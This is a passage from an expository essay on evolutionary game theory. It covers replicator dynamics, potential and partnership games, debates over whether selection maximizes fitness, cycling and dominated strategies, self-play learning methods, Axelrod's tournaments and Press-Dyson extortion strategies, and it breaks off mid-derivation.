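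The outcome also changes if two particular players adapt to each other, each with its own strategy. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows that under these replicator dynamics, each player follows the steepest ascent of its own payoff, with distance measured by the Shahshahani metric. For games between two separate populations, Hofbauer and Sigmund report that a resting point attracts all nearby states only if each side's strategy is the only best response to the other's. The even mix does not meet this condition. If one player starts with a 0.6 chance of playing Hawk and the other with 0.4, the first ends up always playing Hawk and the second always Dove. Their payoffs average 1, the same as the planner achieves with no Hawks, but the first player receives all of it.

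### Games in which both players earn the same

Selection does raise mean fitness in one important class of games. The mean is $\bar f = \sum_{ij} x_i a_{ij} x_j$, in which every type appears twice, once as the player and once as the opponent. If the payoff matrix is symmetric, so that $a_{ij} = a_{ji}$ for every pair, the two appearances contribute equally to the change:

$$\frac{d\bar f}{dt} = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(f)$$

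When the payoff matrix is symmetric, both players in any encounter receive the same payoff. Game theorists call these partnership games. An individual that raises its own payoff raises its partner's by the same amount. Hofbauer and Sigmund show that the replicator equation then follows the natural gradient of half the mean fitness.

Symmetry is also necessary for the gradient of half the mean fitness to match the replicator equation. Any matrix is the sum of a symmetric part and a skew part, whose entries change sign when i and j swap places. Bratus, Novozhilov and Semenov (2017), in *Adaptive Fitness Landscape for Replicator Systems*, point out that mean fitness depends only on the symmetric part. The skew part still affects the types' growth, so the two can match only if the skew part is zero.

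Mean fitness may still rise when the payoff matrix is not symmetric. Fixed fitness is an example, because each row of the matrix then repeats a single number, which usually makes the matrix asymmetric. Bratus and colleagues derive some of the conditions under which selection maximizes mean fitness, but they treat the general question of which matrices meet them as open.

Even in a partnership game, selection may not reach the highest mean fitness. Bratus and colleagues describe three types that get payoffs of 3, 2 and 1 against their own kind and 0 against the others. A population made up of any one type is a local peak in mean fitness. If the shares are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, the fitnesses are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.7, so the third type takes over and the mean rises from 0.6 to 1. Selection behaves here like the local optimizer, whereas a planner would have chosen the first type and got a mean of 3.

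The classic partnership game comes from genetics. Animals carry two copies of most genes, one from each parent, and a gene's different versions are called alleles. In this game, the strategies are the alleles of one gene, and the payoff to a pair of alleles is the survival chance of the animal that carries them. Both alleles are in the same animal, so they get the same payoff and the payoff matrix is symmetric.

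Sickle-cell anaemia is the standard example. In regions with malaria, one copy of the sickle-cell allele protects against the disease, while two copies cause the anaemia. With made-up survival chances of 0.8 for people with no copy, 1 for people with one and 0 for people with two, selection brings the allele to a frequency of one in six. Mean fitness is then 0.833, the highest that any allele frequency can give under random mating, even though one child in 36 still has the anaemia.

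Selection on several genes at once can lower mean fitness from one generation to the next, even if every genotype keeps a fixed fitness. Patrick Moran showed this in 1964 for two genes. Deakin (1973), in *The Effect of Epistasis in the Standard Two-Locus Model*, lists it among Moran's results, along with the findings that allele frequencies alone don't determine mean fitness and that populations generally come to rest away from the stationary points of mean fitness.

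In a simplified example, each organism carries one copy of each of two genes, with alleles A or a for the first and B or b for the second. The combinations AB and ab have fitness 1, and Ab and aB have fitness 0.5. If half the population is AB and half ab, mean fitness is 1. The organisms mate at random, and their offspring take each gene from either parent with equal probability. A quarter of the offspring are then Ab or aB, and mean fitness falls to 0.875, although allele frequencies have not changed. Selection raises the mean to 0.929 among the offspring that reproduce, but mixing their genes lowers it to 0.839 in the next generation. The mean fell because offspring did not inherit their parents' successful combinations intact, even though no organism's fitness depended on its neighbours.

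### A potential that is not the mean payoff

The payoff matrices of the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove are not symmetric, yet in both games selection steadily increases a function, called a potential. Finding it relies on a fact given by Hofbauer and Sigmund, that adding the same number to every entry in one column of the payoff matrix leaves the replicator equation unchanged. The number is a bonus or penalty that everyone receives on meeting a certain type, whatever they play themselves. It shifts all fitnesses equally, so it gives no type an advantage, but it does change the mean fitness.

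In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose everyone who meets a cooperator pays a charge of 5:

| | Against Cooperate | Against Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −2 | 0 |
| Defect | 0 | 1 |

This matrix is symmetric, so selection raises the mean payoff, from −1.61 at 90% cooperators to 1 when everybody defects. The shares of cooperators and defectors are the same as in the original game at every moment. Someone who recorded only the shares couldn't tell whether the population was playing this partnership game or a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the mean payoff falls.

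Subtracting 2 from every payoff against a Dove turns Hawk-Dove into a game in which each player loses 1 against its own type and nothing against the other. Half the population's mean payoff is then p − p² plus a constant, where p is the share of Hawks, so the population does best with an even split.

| Share of Hawks | Hawk's payoff minus Dove's | Potential | Original mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
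| 0 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.21 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 0.9 | −0.8 | 0.09 | −0.62 |
| 1 | −1.0 | 0 | −1.00 |

The slope of the potential is the difference between the two payoffs, so it measures what an individual gains by switching but not how the switch affects others. With two strategies, one can always add up these differences along the line from p = 0 to p = 1, so every two-strategy game has a potential. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential is −c − c²/2, which is highest when nobody cooperates.

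With three or more strategies, a potential exists if some set of column constants makes the matrix symmetric. For payoffs of the form Ax, a condition that Hofbauer and Sigmund give amounts to the following test on every three strategies i, j and k:

$$a_{ij} + a_{jk} + a_{ki} = a_{ik} + a_{kj} + a_{ji}$$

Rock-paper-scissors fails it, and selection in that game can go round in circles.

The economists Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley defined potential games for a fixed set of players. In these games, a single function of all the players' strategies, called the potential, changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone switches strategy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the potential can be 0 for mutual cooperation, 2 when one player defects alone and 3 for mutual defection. The first player to defect earns 5 instead of 3, and the second earns 1 instead of 0, so their gains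 of 2 and 1 equal the increases in the potential. William Sandholm later developed the theory for large populations.

The claim that selection increases some function is therefore much weaker than the claim that it increases the objective. One can compute the potential of Hawk-Dove from its payoffs, but a designer who cared about the animals' welfare would have no reason to choose it as the objective. Writers sometimes confuse the two claims. Jaćimović (2022), in *Natural Gradient in Evolutionary Games*, correctly states that the replicator equation is a natural gradient if the fitnesses are the slopes of one common function. But a remark after the theorem gives half the mean fitness as that function for any payoff matrix, without requiring symmetry, and the Prisoner's Dilemma is a counterexample.

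Bratus and colleagues also include a proposition, false for Hawk-Dove, that an evolutionarily stable equilibrium must be a strict local maximum of mean fitness. The even mix in Hawk-Dove is evolutionarily stable, but a small change in the mix can raise mean fitness. Their proof shows that mean fitness curves downwards at such an equilibrium, but not that it is level there. Another of their theorems gives the missing condition: an equilibrium with all types present is a stationary point of mean fitness only if the skew part of the matrix has no effect there. In a game with two strategies, this requires a symmetric matrix.

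With three strategies, a population can settle at the peak of mean fitness even when the game is asymmetric. In the hypercycle, each type's growth depends on how common the previous type in a ring is. If the three links are equally strong, the population settles at equal shares, which is exactly the peak. Bratus and colleagues set the strengths to 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, and the population then settles where mean fitness is about 0.098, below the peak of 0.101. Even when a population ends at the peak, mean fitness can fall on the way, so finding it there doesn't prove that mean fitness rose throughout. With all strengths at 1 and shares of 0.60, 0.01 and 0.39 in ring order, mean fitness starts at 0.244 and initially decreases.

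### Does natural selection maximize fitness?

Biologists have argued for decades over whether natural selection maximizes fitness. Those who study animal behaviour often assume it does and predict behaviour by asking what would serve the animal best. Many population geneticists reject this assumption because of results like Moran's.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch distinguishes four claims that the word "maximize" can cover. In *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness*, he separates claims about the population's mean fitness from claims about the individual's own fitness, and claims about where selection stops from claims about the direction in which it moves. He argues in a shorter article, *Fitness maximization*, that none of the four implies another.

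The examples above support his claim. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and in Hawk-Dove, mean payoff is below its maximum when selection stops, but no individual could do better by switching. In the sickle-cell case, by contrast, the mean is as high as random mating allows, but some people have a phenotype (the traits an organism shows) that is far from the best available.

Fisher's theorem doesn't support the claim about the mean. In 1972 the geneticist George Price interpreted it as describing only the part of the change in mean fitness that would occur if the effects of genes stayed the same. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this part corresponds to the +0.325 and excludes the −0.530. Some biologists describe the +0.325 as the part of the change due to selection. Birch objects that selection also causes the −0.530, because it changes who the neighbours are. His objection seems right, because the replicator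 equation includes no other process that could account for the −0.530.

#### Grafen's defence

The biologist Alan Grafen defends the individual version. In *Formalizing Darwinism and inclusive fitness theory*, he attributes the geneticists' view that selection maximizes nothing to a misunderstanding of what fitness maximization means. He adds in *The formal darwinism project in outline* that gradient functions and other functions that rise over time don't capture the biologist's concept. On this view, fitness maximization means that organisms come to behave as if each were trying to maximize its own fitness. A falling mean in the Prisoner's Dilemma is no objection to this, because it doesn't imply that a population's mean fitness must rise.

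His method is to write down an optimization problem with a set of feasible phenotypes and a quantity to maximize, which is the individual's expected fitness relative to the population mean. He then connects this problem to the Price equation through two concepts. There is "scope for selection" if some quantity that offspring inherit as an average of their parents' contributions would change in the next generation. There is "potential for positive selection" if some feasible phenotype would have spread had it been present. As Birch summarizes them, Grafen proves four links:

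- If every individual behaves optimally, there is neither scope nor potential.
- If all fall short of the optimum equally, there is potential but no scope.
- If individuals differ in how well they do, there is scope, and each gene's frequency changes according to its covariance with success.
- If there is neither scope nor potential, every individual is behaving optimally.

The proofs assume no mutation and fair inheritance. The original version also excluded social interaction and frequency dependence, and therefore the Prisoner's Dilemma and Hawk-Dove. Grafen later included social interaction by replacing individual fitness with inclusive fitness, which also counts an individual's effects on its relatives. For frequency dependence, Andy Gardner and John Welch suggested treating the current make-up of the population as part of the environment. This works for a population of defectors, where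 each defector does the best it can given the others. But in Hawk-Dove, the optimum then changes as the population does. When 10% of the population are Hawks, the optimal phenotype is Hawk, but if everyone adopted it, everyone would earn −1.

#### The critics

Birch accepts the mathematics but doubts that it shows where evolution will stop. The sickle-cell population is at a stable equilibrium and still has both scope and potential for selection, since people differ in fitness and a phenotype that resists malaria does better than the average. Conversely, if everyone carried exactly one copy of the sickle-cell allele, everyone would have the best phenotype, so there would be neither scope nor potential. But after one round of random mating, a quarter of the children would have two copies and a quarter would have none. With the survival chances used earlier, mean fitness would drop from 1 to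 0.7. Grafen himself had pointed out such cases.

Okasha and Paternotte, in *Adaptation, Fitness and the Selection-Optimality Links*, are broadly sympathetic to the project and agree that Darwin's argument needs a formal account of design, though they allow that one could question whether an optimization problem captures design. Birch also credits them with the point that Grafen's definition of scope for selection counts hypothetical inherited quantities as well as real genes, so any difference in fitness creates scope, even if no actual gene is becoming more common. This makes the absence of scope even more different from an ordinary equilibrium, at which gene frequencies merely stop changing.

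Other critics object to how much is claimed. In 2014 Grafen wrote of "a very general expectation of something close to fitness maximisation", which Orzack disputes in *A commentary on "The Formal Darwinism Project"*. Sarkar argues in *Formal Darwinism* that mean fitness is typically not at a maximum under frequency-dependent selection, and that it is implausible that selection maximizes anything closely related to fitness. Two-strategy games are a partial answer to Sarkar, because selection in them maximizes a potential whose slope is a difference in fitness. This doesn't help Grafen much, because the potential is a property of the whole population and not a quantity that any organism behaves as if it were maximizing.

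A different defence gives mutation a larger role. Peter Hammerstein compared an evolving population to a streetcar that makes several temporary stops, which depend on genetic details, before a final stop that depends mainly on how well the phenotypes perform. For instance, a mutation that protected against malaria without causing anaemia would move the population on from the sickle-cell equilibrium. Hammerstein argued that the final stop is a Nash equilibrium, so each individual there does the best it can against the others. According to Birch, this conclusion holds only if the environment stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations occur, and theory can't establish either condition. He recommends looking for maximization principles that hold under stated conditions, then checking whether those conditions held while a particular trait evolved.

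## Cycles, chaos and the survival of dominated strategies

In Hammerstein's streetcar analogy, the population eventually reaches a final stop. In some games, though, a population under selection never settles, even if the environment stays the same and no mutations occur, so it has no end point to compare with an optimizer's choice.

### Rock-Paper-Scissors

Paper beats Rock, Scissors beats Paper, and Rock beats Scissors. Suppose a win pays w, a loss costs l and a tie pays nothing. If r, p and s are the shares of the three strategies, their fitnesses are

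$$f_R = ws - lp, \qquad f_P = wr - ls, \qquad f_S = wp - lr$$

and the mean fitness is (w − l)Q, where Q = rp + ps + sr. Each share grows at the relative rate $f_i - \bar f$, so the logarithm of the product of the shares changes at the sum of the three rates:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln(rps) = f_R + f_P + f_S - 3\bar f = (w - l)(1 - 3Q)$$

Q reaches its maximum of 1/3 only when the three shares are equal. Everywhere else the second bracket is positive, so the sign of w − l determines whether the product rises or falls.

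If w = l, the game is zero-sum and the product of the three shares stays constant. Suppose w = l = 1 and the population starts with 60% Rock, 20% Paper and 20% Scissors. The product is 0.024, and the population moves around a closed loop of states with that product. Each share swings between 60% and about 12.6% forever. Mean fitness is zero throughout. At the start, the variance in fitness alone would raise mean fitness at a rate of 0.064, but the changing mix of opponents lowers it at the same rate.

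If a win adds more to a strategy's payoff than a loss subtracts, the product of the three shares rises and the population spirals in to equal shares. If a loss subtracts more, the population spirals out towards the boundary, where at least one strategy is missing. Hofbauer and Sigmund report a theorem by Christopher Zeeman for the general case, where the three wins and three losses can all differ in size. The population spirals inward if the product of the wins is larger than the product of the losses and outward if it is smaller, and it follows closed loops if the two are equal.

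With w = 1 and l = 2, the outward spiral produces long periods in which nearly everyone plays the same strategy. While that strategy is Rock, Paper's share grows at a relative rate of 1 and Scissors' share shrinks at a relative rate of 2. By the time Paper takes over, Scissors is so rare that it takes about twice as long to recover as Paper did, so each period lasts about twice as long as the one before.

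The closed loops of the zero-sum game also depend on continuous time. With separate generations, the growth factors of the three types average exactly one. The product of three unequal positive numbers with an average of one is less than one, so the product of the shares shrinks every generation and the population slowly spirals outward.

### What the time average reveals

For a population that cycles, one can still ask for its average composition over a long time T. Dividing the total change in the logarithm of a share by T gives

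$$\frac{1}{T}\ln\frac{x_i(T)}{x_i(0)} = \text{the time average of } (f_i - \bar f)$$

If every share stays above some positive minimum, the left side goes to zero as T grows, so over a long period each strategy earns the same on average as the population. Payoffs are linear in the shares, so all strategies earn the same against the average mix, which makes that mix a Nash equilibrium. In zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors, that mix is one third of each strategy.

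The population on the loop is never at that mix, so predicting an even population from the time average would be wrong at every moment. The probability that two members chosen at random play the same strategy is 1/3 when the shares are equal, 0.44 at 60% Rock, and above 1/3 everywhere on the loop.

When the spiral goes outward, even the average does not settle. If each near-uniform period lasts twice as long as the last, then at the end of a Rock period the population has spent about 4/7 of its history at Rock, 2/7 at Scissors and 1/7 at Paper. At the end of the next period, Paper has the 4/7. The average keeps moving round a triangle called the Shapley triangle. Hofbauer, Sorin and Viossat (2009), in *Time Average Replicator and Best-Reply Dynamics*, explain such results by proving that the replicator equation's time average comes to behave like a population whose members keep switching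 to their best response. They also cite a known three-player counterexample in which the time average over a cycle is not a Nash equilibrium.

Whether or not the population cycles, the replicator equation limits how much any one strategy could have out-earned the population average. For strategy k, the total difference from time 0 to T is $\ln(x_k(T)/x_k(0))$, which cannot exceed $\ln(1/x_k(0))$. If k starts at one third, the total is at most ln 3, or about 1.1, however long the period. Machine-learning researchers call this "no regret", and Hofbauer and colleagues show that it holds for any bounded stream of payoffs. The population therefore does about as well in the long run as an ideal maximizer that had to pick one strategy in advance and keep it. An ideal maximizer that could observe the current mix would do better. At 60% Rock, it would play Paper and earn 0.4, while the population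 earns zero.

### Climbing and rotating

Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 1 and a loss of 2 is the sum of two simpler games. In the first, both players lose 0.5 whenever they choose differently. The second is zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors with stakes of 1.5. The winner therefore gets −0.5 + 1.5 = 1 and the loser gets −0.5 − 1.5 = −2. The first game has a potential, which selection increases by moving the population towards a single type. The second only makes the population cycle, so together they produce the outward spiral.

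Ozan Candogan and colleagues showed in 2011 that any game with finitely many players and strategies splits in a similar way. They link two combinations of the players' strategies if a single player can move between them by switching strategy, and they label each link with that player's gain. In the potential part of the game, the gains add up to zero around every closed loop of links. In the harmonic part, the gains from all the possible switches away from any one combination add up to zero. The remaining part affects the players' payoffs but not what they gain by switching. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* connects this split to selection by proving that the replicator dynamics of a purely harmonic game have a conserved quantity and repeatedly bring almost every population back close to its starting point.

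David Balduzzi and colleagues published a related split in 2018 for players who adjust continuous parameters, such as the weights of neural networks. They tabulate how each player's gradient changes with every parameter, then split the table into a symmetric and a skew part. Suppose one player controls x and tries to increase xy, while the other controls y and tries to decrease it. If both follow their gradients, then dx/dt = y and dy/dt = −x, so (x, y) circles the equilibrium at (0, 0). With steps of finite size α, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1 + α² each step. At α = 0.1 the distance doubles in about 139 steps, although each player is improving its own score as fast as it can. Balduzzi and colleagues add a correction, computed from the skew part, that turns the steps inward in this example.

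We can't predict where a population will end up from the relative size of the two parts. With a win of 1 and a loss of 1.01, the rotating part of Rock-Paper-Scissors is about 200 times as strong as the climbing part, and the population circles many times. It still ends up near the boundary, because rotation never changes the product of the shares and the climbing part slowly reduces it.

### Recurrence and chaos

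With three strategies in a single population, the replicator equation cannot be chaotic. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that simulations with four strategies show chaotic attractors, on which tiny differences in the starting shares grow until long-range prediction is impossible.

Learning can be chaotic even with only two individual learners and three strategies each. In 2002 Yuzuru Sato, Eizo Akiyama and J. Doyne Farmer studied two players who learn Rock-Paper-Scissors by reinforcement, each adjusting its own probabilities. Their learning follows the replicator equation for two populations. If the game is zero-sum and the payoffs for ties favour one player, some starting points lead to regular motion and others to chaos. Sato and colleagues concluded that we should be careful about assuming real people will learn to play a Nash equilibrium.

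In 2018, Panayotis Mertikopoulos, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras proved a more general result for a large family of no-regret learning methods, including the replicator equation. In two-player zero-sum games that have an equilibrium in which both players use all their strategies, almost every continuous-time path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often. The players' strategies never settle, although both players have no regret and their average strategies approach equilibrium.

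### Dominated strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the population is doing. An ideal maximizer never plays a strictly dominated strategy, since a better one is always available. Selection under the replicator equation also drives such strategies toward extinction, even in a population that cycles or behaves chaotically. If a strategy earns 0.1 less than another in every state, the ratio of its share to the other's shrinks in proportion to $e^{-0.1t}$, just as it does with fixed payoffs.

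Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, trace this result to a property they call convex monotonicity. Whenever a mixture of strategies earns more than a given strategy, the growth rates of the strategies in the mixture, averaged with the same weights, must exceed that strategy's growth rate. They show that this property is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for a selection process to eliminate all strictly dominated pure strategies.

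Many plausible processes lack the property. Under the replicator equation, one can picture individuals who meet a random member of the population and may copy it if it earns more. Under the Smith dynamic, they instead pick a strategy from the full list of possible strategies and may adopt it if it pays better than their current one. Hofbauer and Sandholm (2011), in *Survival of dominated strategies under evolutionary dynamics*, prove that for any process that meets four conditions there is a game in which a strictly dominated strategy survives from most starting points:

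- Continuity: small changes in payoffs or shares cause only small changes in the direction and speed of motion.
- Positive correlation: whenever the population is moving, growth rates correlate positively with payoffs.
- Nash stationarity: the population rests only at Nash equilibria.
- Innovation: if nobody plays some best response and the population is not at a Nash equilibrium, that strategy begins to appear.

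The replicator equation violates the last two, because a missing strategy stays missing.

Hofbauer and Sandholm first construct a game that keeps every such process moving, which they call the hypnodisk game. They start with three strategies and a payoff of 1 for matching one's opponent, which pushes the population away from equal shares. Then they draw two circles around the point of equal shares. They leave the payoffs unchanged inside the inner circle and reverse the incentives outside the outer one, which pushes the population back in. Between the circles, the incentives gradually rotate through 180 degrees. Any process with positive correlation enters the ring between the circles and keeps circling, because the ring contains no Nash equilibrium where it could rest.

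Next they add an exact copy of the third strategy, a "twin". When the third strategy is a best response, so is its twin, and innovation keeps the twin from disappearing. Finally they lower the twin's payoff by a small amount d in every state. The original now strictly dominates the twin. But the process is continuous, so a small enough d barely changes the cycle, and the "feeble twin" survives.

The handicap can be considerable. Hofbauer and Sandholm studied Rock-Paper-Scissors with a win of 1, a loss of 2 and a feeble twin of Scissors that always earns d less than Scissors does. They calculated that under the Smith dynamic the twin's share keeps returning to at least 10% for d up to 0.31, and to at least 1% for d up to 0.66. Paper loses to Scissors, so a Paper player who happens to consider the twin finds it an improvement and switches without first comparing it with Scissors.

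Small departures from pure copying can also let a dominated strategy survive. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of Scissors to an exact twin stays constant, but if the twin's payoff is even slightly lower, the twin steadily declines relative to Scissors. When Hofbauer and Sandholm combined 90% of the replicator equation with 10% of the Smith dynamic, exact twins moved towards equal shares, and a feeble twin survived. They accept that people who recognize a strategy as dominated will avoid it, but doubt that people can always recognize one in a large game, because that requires comparing payoffs across every state of the population.

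Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, trace the effect to an advantage for rare strategies. If people find a strategy on a list, the number who adopt it doesn't shrink in proportion to its share, so its relative growth is very fast when it is rare. Pure imitation can give rare strategies an advantage as well. Suppose people who meet someone with their own strategy try once more to find someone different, and then adopt the other person's strategy with a probability proportional to its payoff. Those with a common strategy try again more often, and so leave it more often. With two strategies that pay fixed amounts $u_1 > u_2$, the population comes to rest where

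$$\frac{u_2}{u_1} = \frac{1 + x_2}{1 + x_1}$$

If the worse strategy's payoff is 80% of the better one's, it keeps a third of the population. If its payoff is two thirds of the better one's, it keeps a fifth. Nothing cycles in this example and the payoffs never change, so an ideal maximizer would easily choose the better strategy. The result depends on people adopting strategies without comparing them with their current ones. If people switch only to strategies that currently have higher payoffs, a dominated strategy can't survive when there are just two strategies, though Mertikopoulos and Viossat show that it can in larger games that cycle.

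A strategy's survival alone therefore does not show that a maximizer might play it. That inference is safe if types multiply strictly according to payoff, as under the replicator equation, but not if people choose from a list, follow the majority or seek out the unusual.

### Self-play

An AI system that learns a game by self-play has a fixed reward rule, such as 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. But the expected reward for an action depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent is a copy that changes as the system learns, so the system has no fixed objective. Its action probabilities correspond to the shares in a population, and they can cycle for the same reasons.

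The policy gradient's slowness with rarely chosen actions becomes a bigger problem when the objective changes. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019) demonstrate this in *Neural Replicator Dynamics* with matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match. The opponent shows heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest, and the learner has a third option that always loses. The policy gradient's total shortfall compared with always playing tails grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the shortfall of the multiplicative weights method stays roughly constant.

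Their remedy, NeuRD, is a one-line change to the algorithm that drops the factor $\pi_i$ from the policy gradient. Each step then changes the score of action i by $\eta\,(f_i - J)$, where η is the learning rate and J is again the policy's average reward.

For an action with a probability of 0.001, the new rule raises the score a thousand times as much as the old rule does for the same advantage. In the simplest setting, with one decision and a separate score for each action, the new rule is the replicator equation in discrete time. In a neural network, it skips the gradient through the softmax and leaves the rest of the training unchanged.

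Hennes and colleagues tested networks on two small poker games and the card game Goofspiel, and reversed the rewards at regular intervals. They measured how much the players could gain in total by switching to best responses. NeuRD reduced this amount faster and to a lower level than the policy gradient in all three games.

NeuRD inherits the replicator equation's weakness along with its strengths. Theory guarantees that its average policy approaches equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, but the current policy can go on circling. Averaging all the networks from a long training run is cumbersome, so for these experiments the team used a method that Julien Perolat and colleagues had developed to make the current policy itself converge. It gives each action a bonus of $-\tau \ln x_i$, which is larger for rarer actions. In zero-sum Rock-Paper-Scissors, the product of the shares then grows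 at the relative rate

$$3\tau \sum_i \left(x_i - \tfrac13\right)\ln x_i$$

which is positive everywhere except at equal shares. The closed loops become inward spirals.

The bonus also favors rare strategies, so it too helps dominated ones survive. When learning stops, an action whose payoff is d lower than another's has $e^{-d/\tau}$ times its probability. With d = 0.2 and τ = 0.1, the ratio is 13.5%. Later methods remove this distortion in stages. They base the bonus on how rare an action is relative to a reference policy, train until the policy settles, make that policy the new reference and repeat. In the example, the ratio falls by the same factor each time, to 1.8% after the second round and 0.2% after the third. DeepMind's DeepNash combined this procedure with NeuRD and reached human expert level at the board game Stratego in 2022.

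These guarantees are for two-player zero-sum games. For symmetric games in general, there is a proof that softmax policy gradient returns to an ESS after a small disturbance, which Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, credit to Bernasconi and colleagues. Their own paper deals with a large population of policy-gradient learners who play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which defecting always earns c more than cooperating, and a partner's cooperation is worth b. Each episode has two rounds, and partners stay together for the second only if both cooperated in the first. Over an episode, the average advantage of cooperating is

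$$\Delta G = b\,\mathrm{Var} - 2c$$

where Var is the variance of the cooperation probabilities across the population. Let b be 10 and c be 1. If every learner cooperates with a probability of 0.5, ΔG is −2 and training pushes them all towards defection. If half of them almost always cooperate and half almost never do, the average is still 0.5, but ΔG is close to +0.5 and training makes everyone more cooperative. Russell and colleagues prove that a population with enough initial variance ends up more cooperative than it began, though it stops short of full cooperation.

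## Cooperation, extortion and the goals that selection favours

The learners that Russell and colleagues studied became more cooperative even though each pursued only its own reward. Results like this encourage the broader argument that cooperation wins in evolution, so a capable optimizer would choose it too. The best-known evidence for cooperation's evolutionary success comes from computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980.

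### Axelrod's tournaments

Axelrod invited game theorists and others to submit programs for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which the same two players play many rounds and can react to earlier moves. Fourteen programs entered the first tournament and 62 entered the second. Tit for Tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both. It also became the most common program when Axelrod let the entries multiply in proportion to their scores.

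Tit for Tat never earns more than its opponent in a match, because it defects only after the opponent has. It still won the tournament on total points because it had long runs of mutual cooperation with many of the entries, while more aggressive programs lost points in rounds of mutual punishment.

This result depends on how long matches last. With the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, let there be a 90% chance of another round after each one, so that a match lasts ten rounds on average. The expected totals for the player on the left are:

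| | Against Tit for Tat | Against Always Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for Tat | 30 | 9 |
| Always Defect | 14 | 10 |

Tit for Tat and Always Defect each do better than the other in a population where they are already common. Tit for Tat spreads only if it starts with more than one seventeenth of the population, or about 6%. If the chance of another round is 75%, it needs more than 20% of the population. If that chance is below 50%, Always Defect does better however common Tit for Tat is.

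The result also depends on which strategies enter and whether players make mistakes. Axelrod found that Tit for Two Tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, would have won the first tournament. In the second it came 24th, because some of the new programs exploited its failure to respond to single defections. If one of two Tit for Tat players defects by accident, they then take turns defecting and average 2.5 per round instead of 3. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* names two later champions, both largely cooperative. Generous Tit for Tat sometimes cooperates after the other player defects. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and changes it after a payoff of 0 or 1.

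An ideal maximizer's best strategy in this game depends on its opponent. In ten-round matches, it should cooperate with Tit for Tat, scoring 30, and defect every time against a program that always cooperates, scoring 50. The tournaments therefore show that cooperating can score well against opponents that reciprocate, a result that depends on the opponents as much as on cooperation.

### Who meets whom

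Cooperators can also spread in a Prisoner's Dilemma with only one round, provided that they meet each other more often than chance would bring about. Skyrms (1994), in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision*, showed how to calculate fitness in such a population. The fitness of type B is

$$f_B = \sum_i P(A_i \mid B)\,\pi(B \mid A_i)$$

where $P(A_i \mid B)$ is the probability that an individual of type B meets one of type $A_i$, and $\pi(B \mid A_i)$ is B's payoff in that meeting. Under random pairing, the probability is simply the share of $A_i$, the same for every type.

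A simple kind of non-random pairing gives each individual a partner of its own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise. If c is the share of cooperators, then

$$f_C - f_D = 2r - (1 - r)(1 + c)$$

With r = 0 this is −(1 + c), the cooperators' disadvantage under random pairing. Cooperators can invade a population of defectors if r is above one third, and they take over completely if r is at least one half. Between those values, the two types coexist. At r = 0.4, the population settles at one third cooperators, and everyone earns 1.8 on average, compared with 1 if everybody defected.

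None of this changes the payoffs within a pair. An individual whose partner's move is fixed still gains 2 by defecting against a cooperator and 1 by defecting against a defector. With r = 0.6 and nearly everyone cooperating, a cooperator earns 3, while a rare defector averages 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6, because it often meets another defector. But if a cooperator could switch to defection and keep its cooperative partner, it would earn 5.

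Skyrms connected this to a dispute about rational choice. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey calculates the value of an act with probabilities conditional on the act, as the fitness formula does. An agent that decides this way would count its cooperation as evidence that its partner will cooperate, and might therefore cooperate, whereas an agent that uses the same probabilities for every act would defect. So whether selection favours the act an ideal maximizer would choose depends on which expected payoff the maximizer calculates.

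A similar ambiguity arises for a local optimizer. Suppose an engineer trains one policy, with cooperation probability x, against an exact copy of itself. If the gradient includes the effect of changing both copies, the objective is 1 + 3x − x², and training leads to full cooperation. If the copy's behaviour is held fixed when computing the gradient, the gradient is −(1 + x), and training leads to defection, even though the two players are always identical.

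Kinship, limited movement and partner choice can all make pairing non-random. Non-random pairing can bring cooperators together, but it can also make them meet defectors more often than they would by chance. Anyone who explains cooperation by assortment therefore has to identify what causes the assortment.

### Extortion against a single opponent

In *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (2012), the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson described strategies that seemed to undermine the lesson of Axelrod's tournaments. They studied strategies that depend only on the last round. Each consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of that round. They proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage over an opponent with such a short memory if the same game repeats indefinitely.

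An extortion strategy is a choice of these four probabilities that guarantees its player a fixed multiple of the opponent's gains. If X is the extortioner, Y is the opponent and χ is the extortion factor, the long-run average scores satisfy

$$s_X - 1 = \chi\,(s_Y - 1)$$

The 1 is the payoff for mutual defection. For χ = 3, one such strategy cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after only X cooperated, 7/26 after only X defected, and 0 after mutual defection.

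A short proof by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, explains why the opponent can't escape. Over a long match, the average change in X's cooperation from one round to the next must be zero. Let $v_{CC}$, $v_{CD}$, $v_{DC}$ and $v_{DD}$ be the long-run frequencies of the four outcomes, with X's move first. For the strategy above, this condition is

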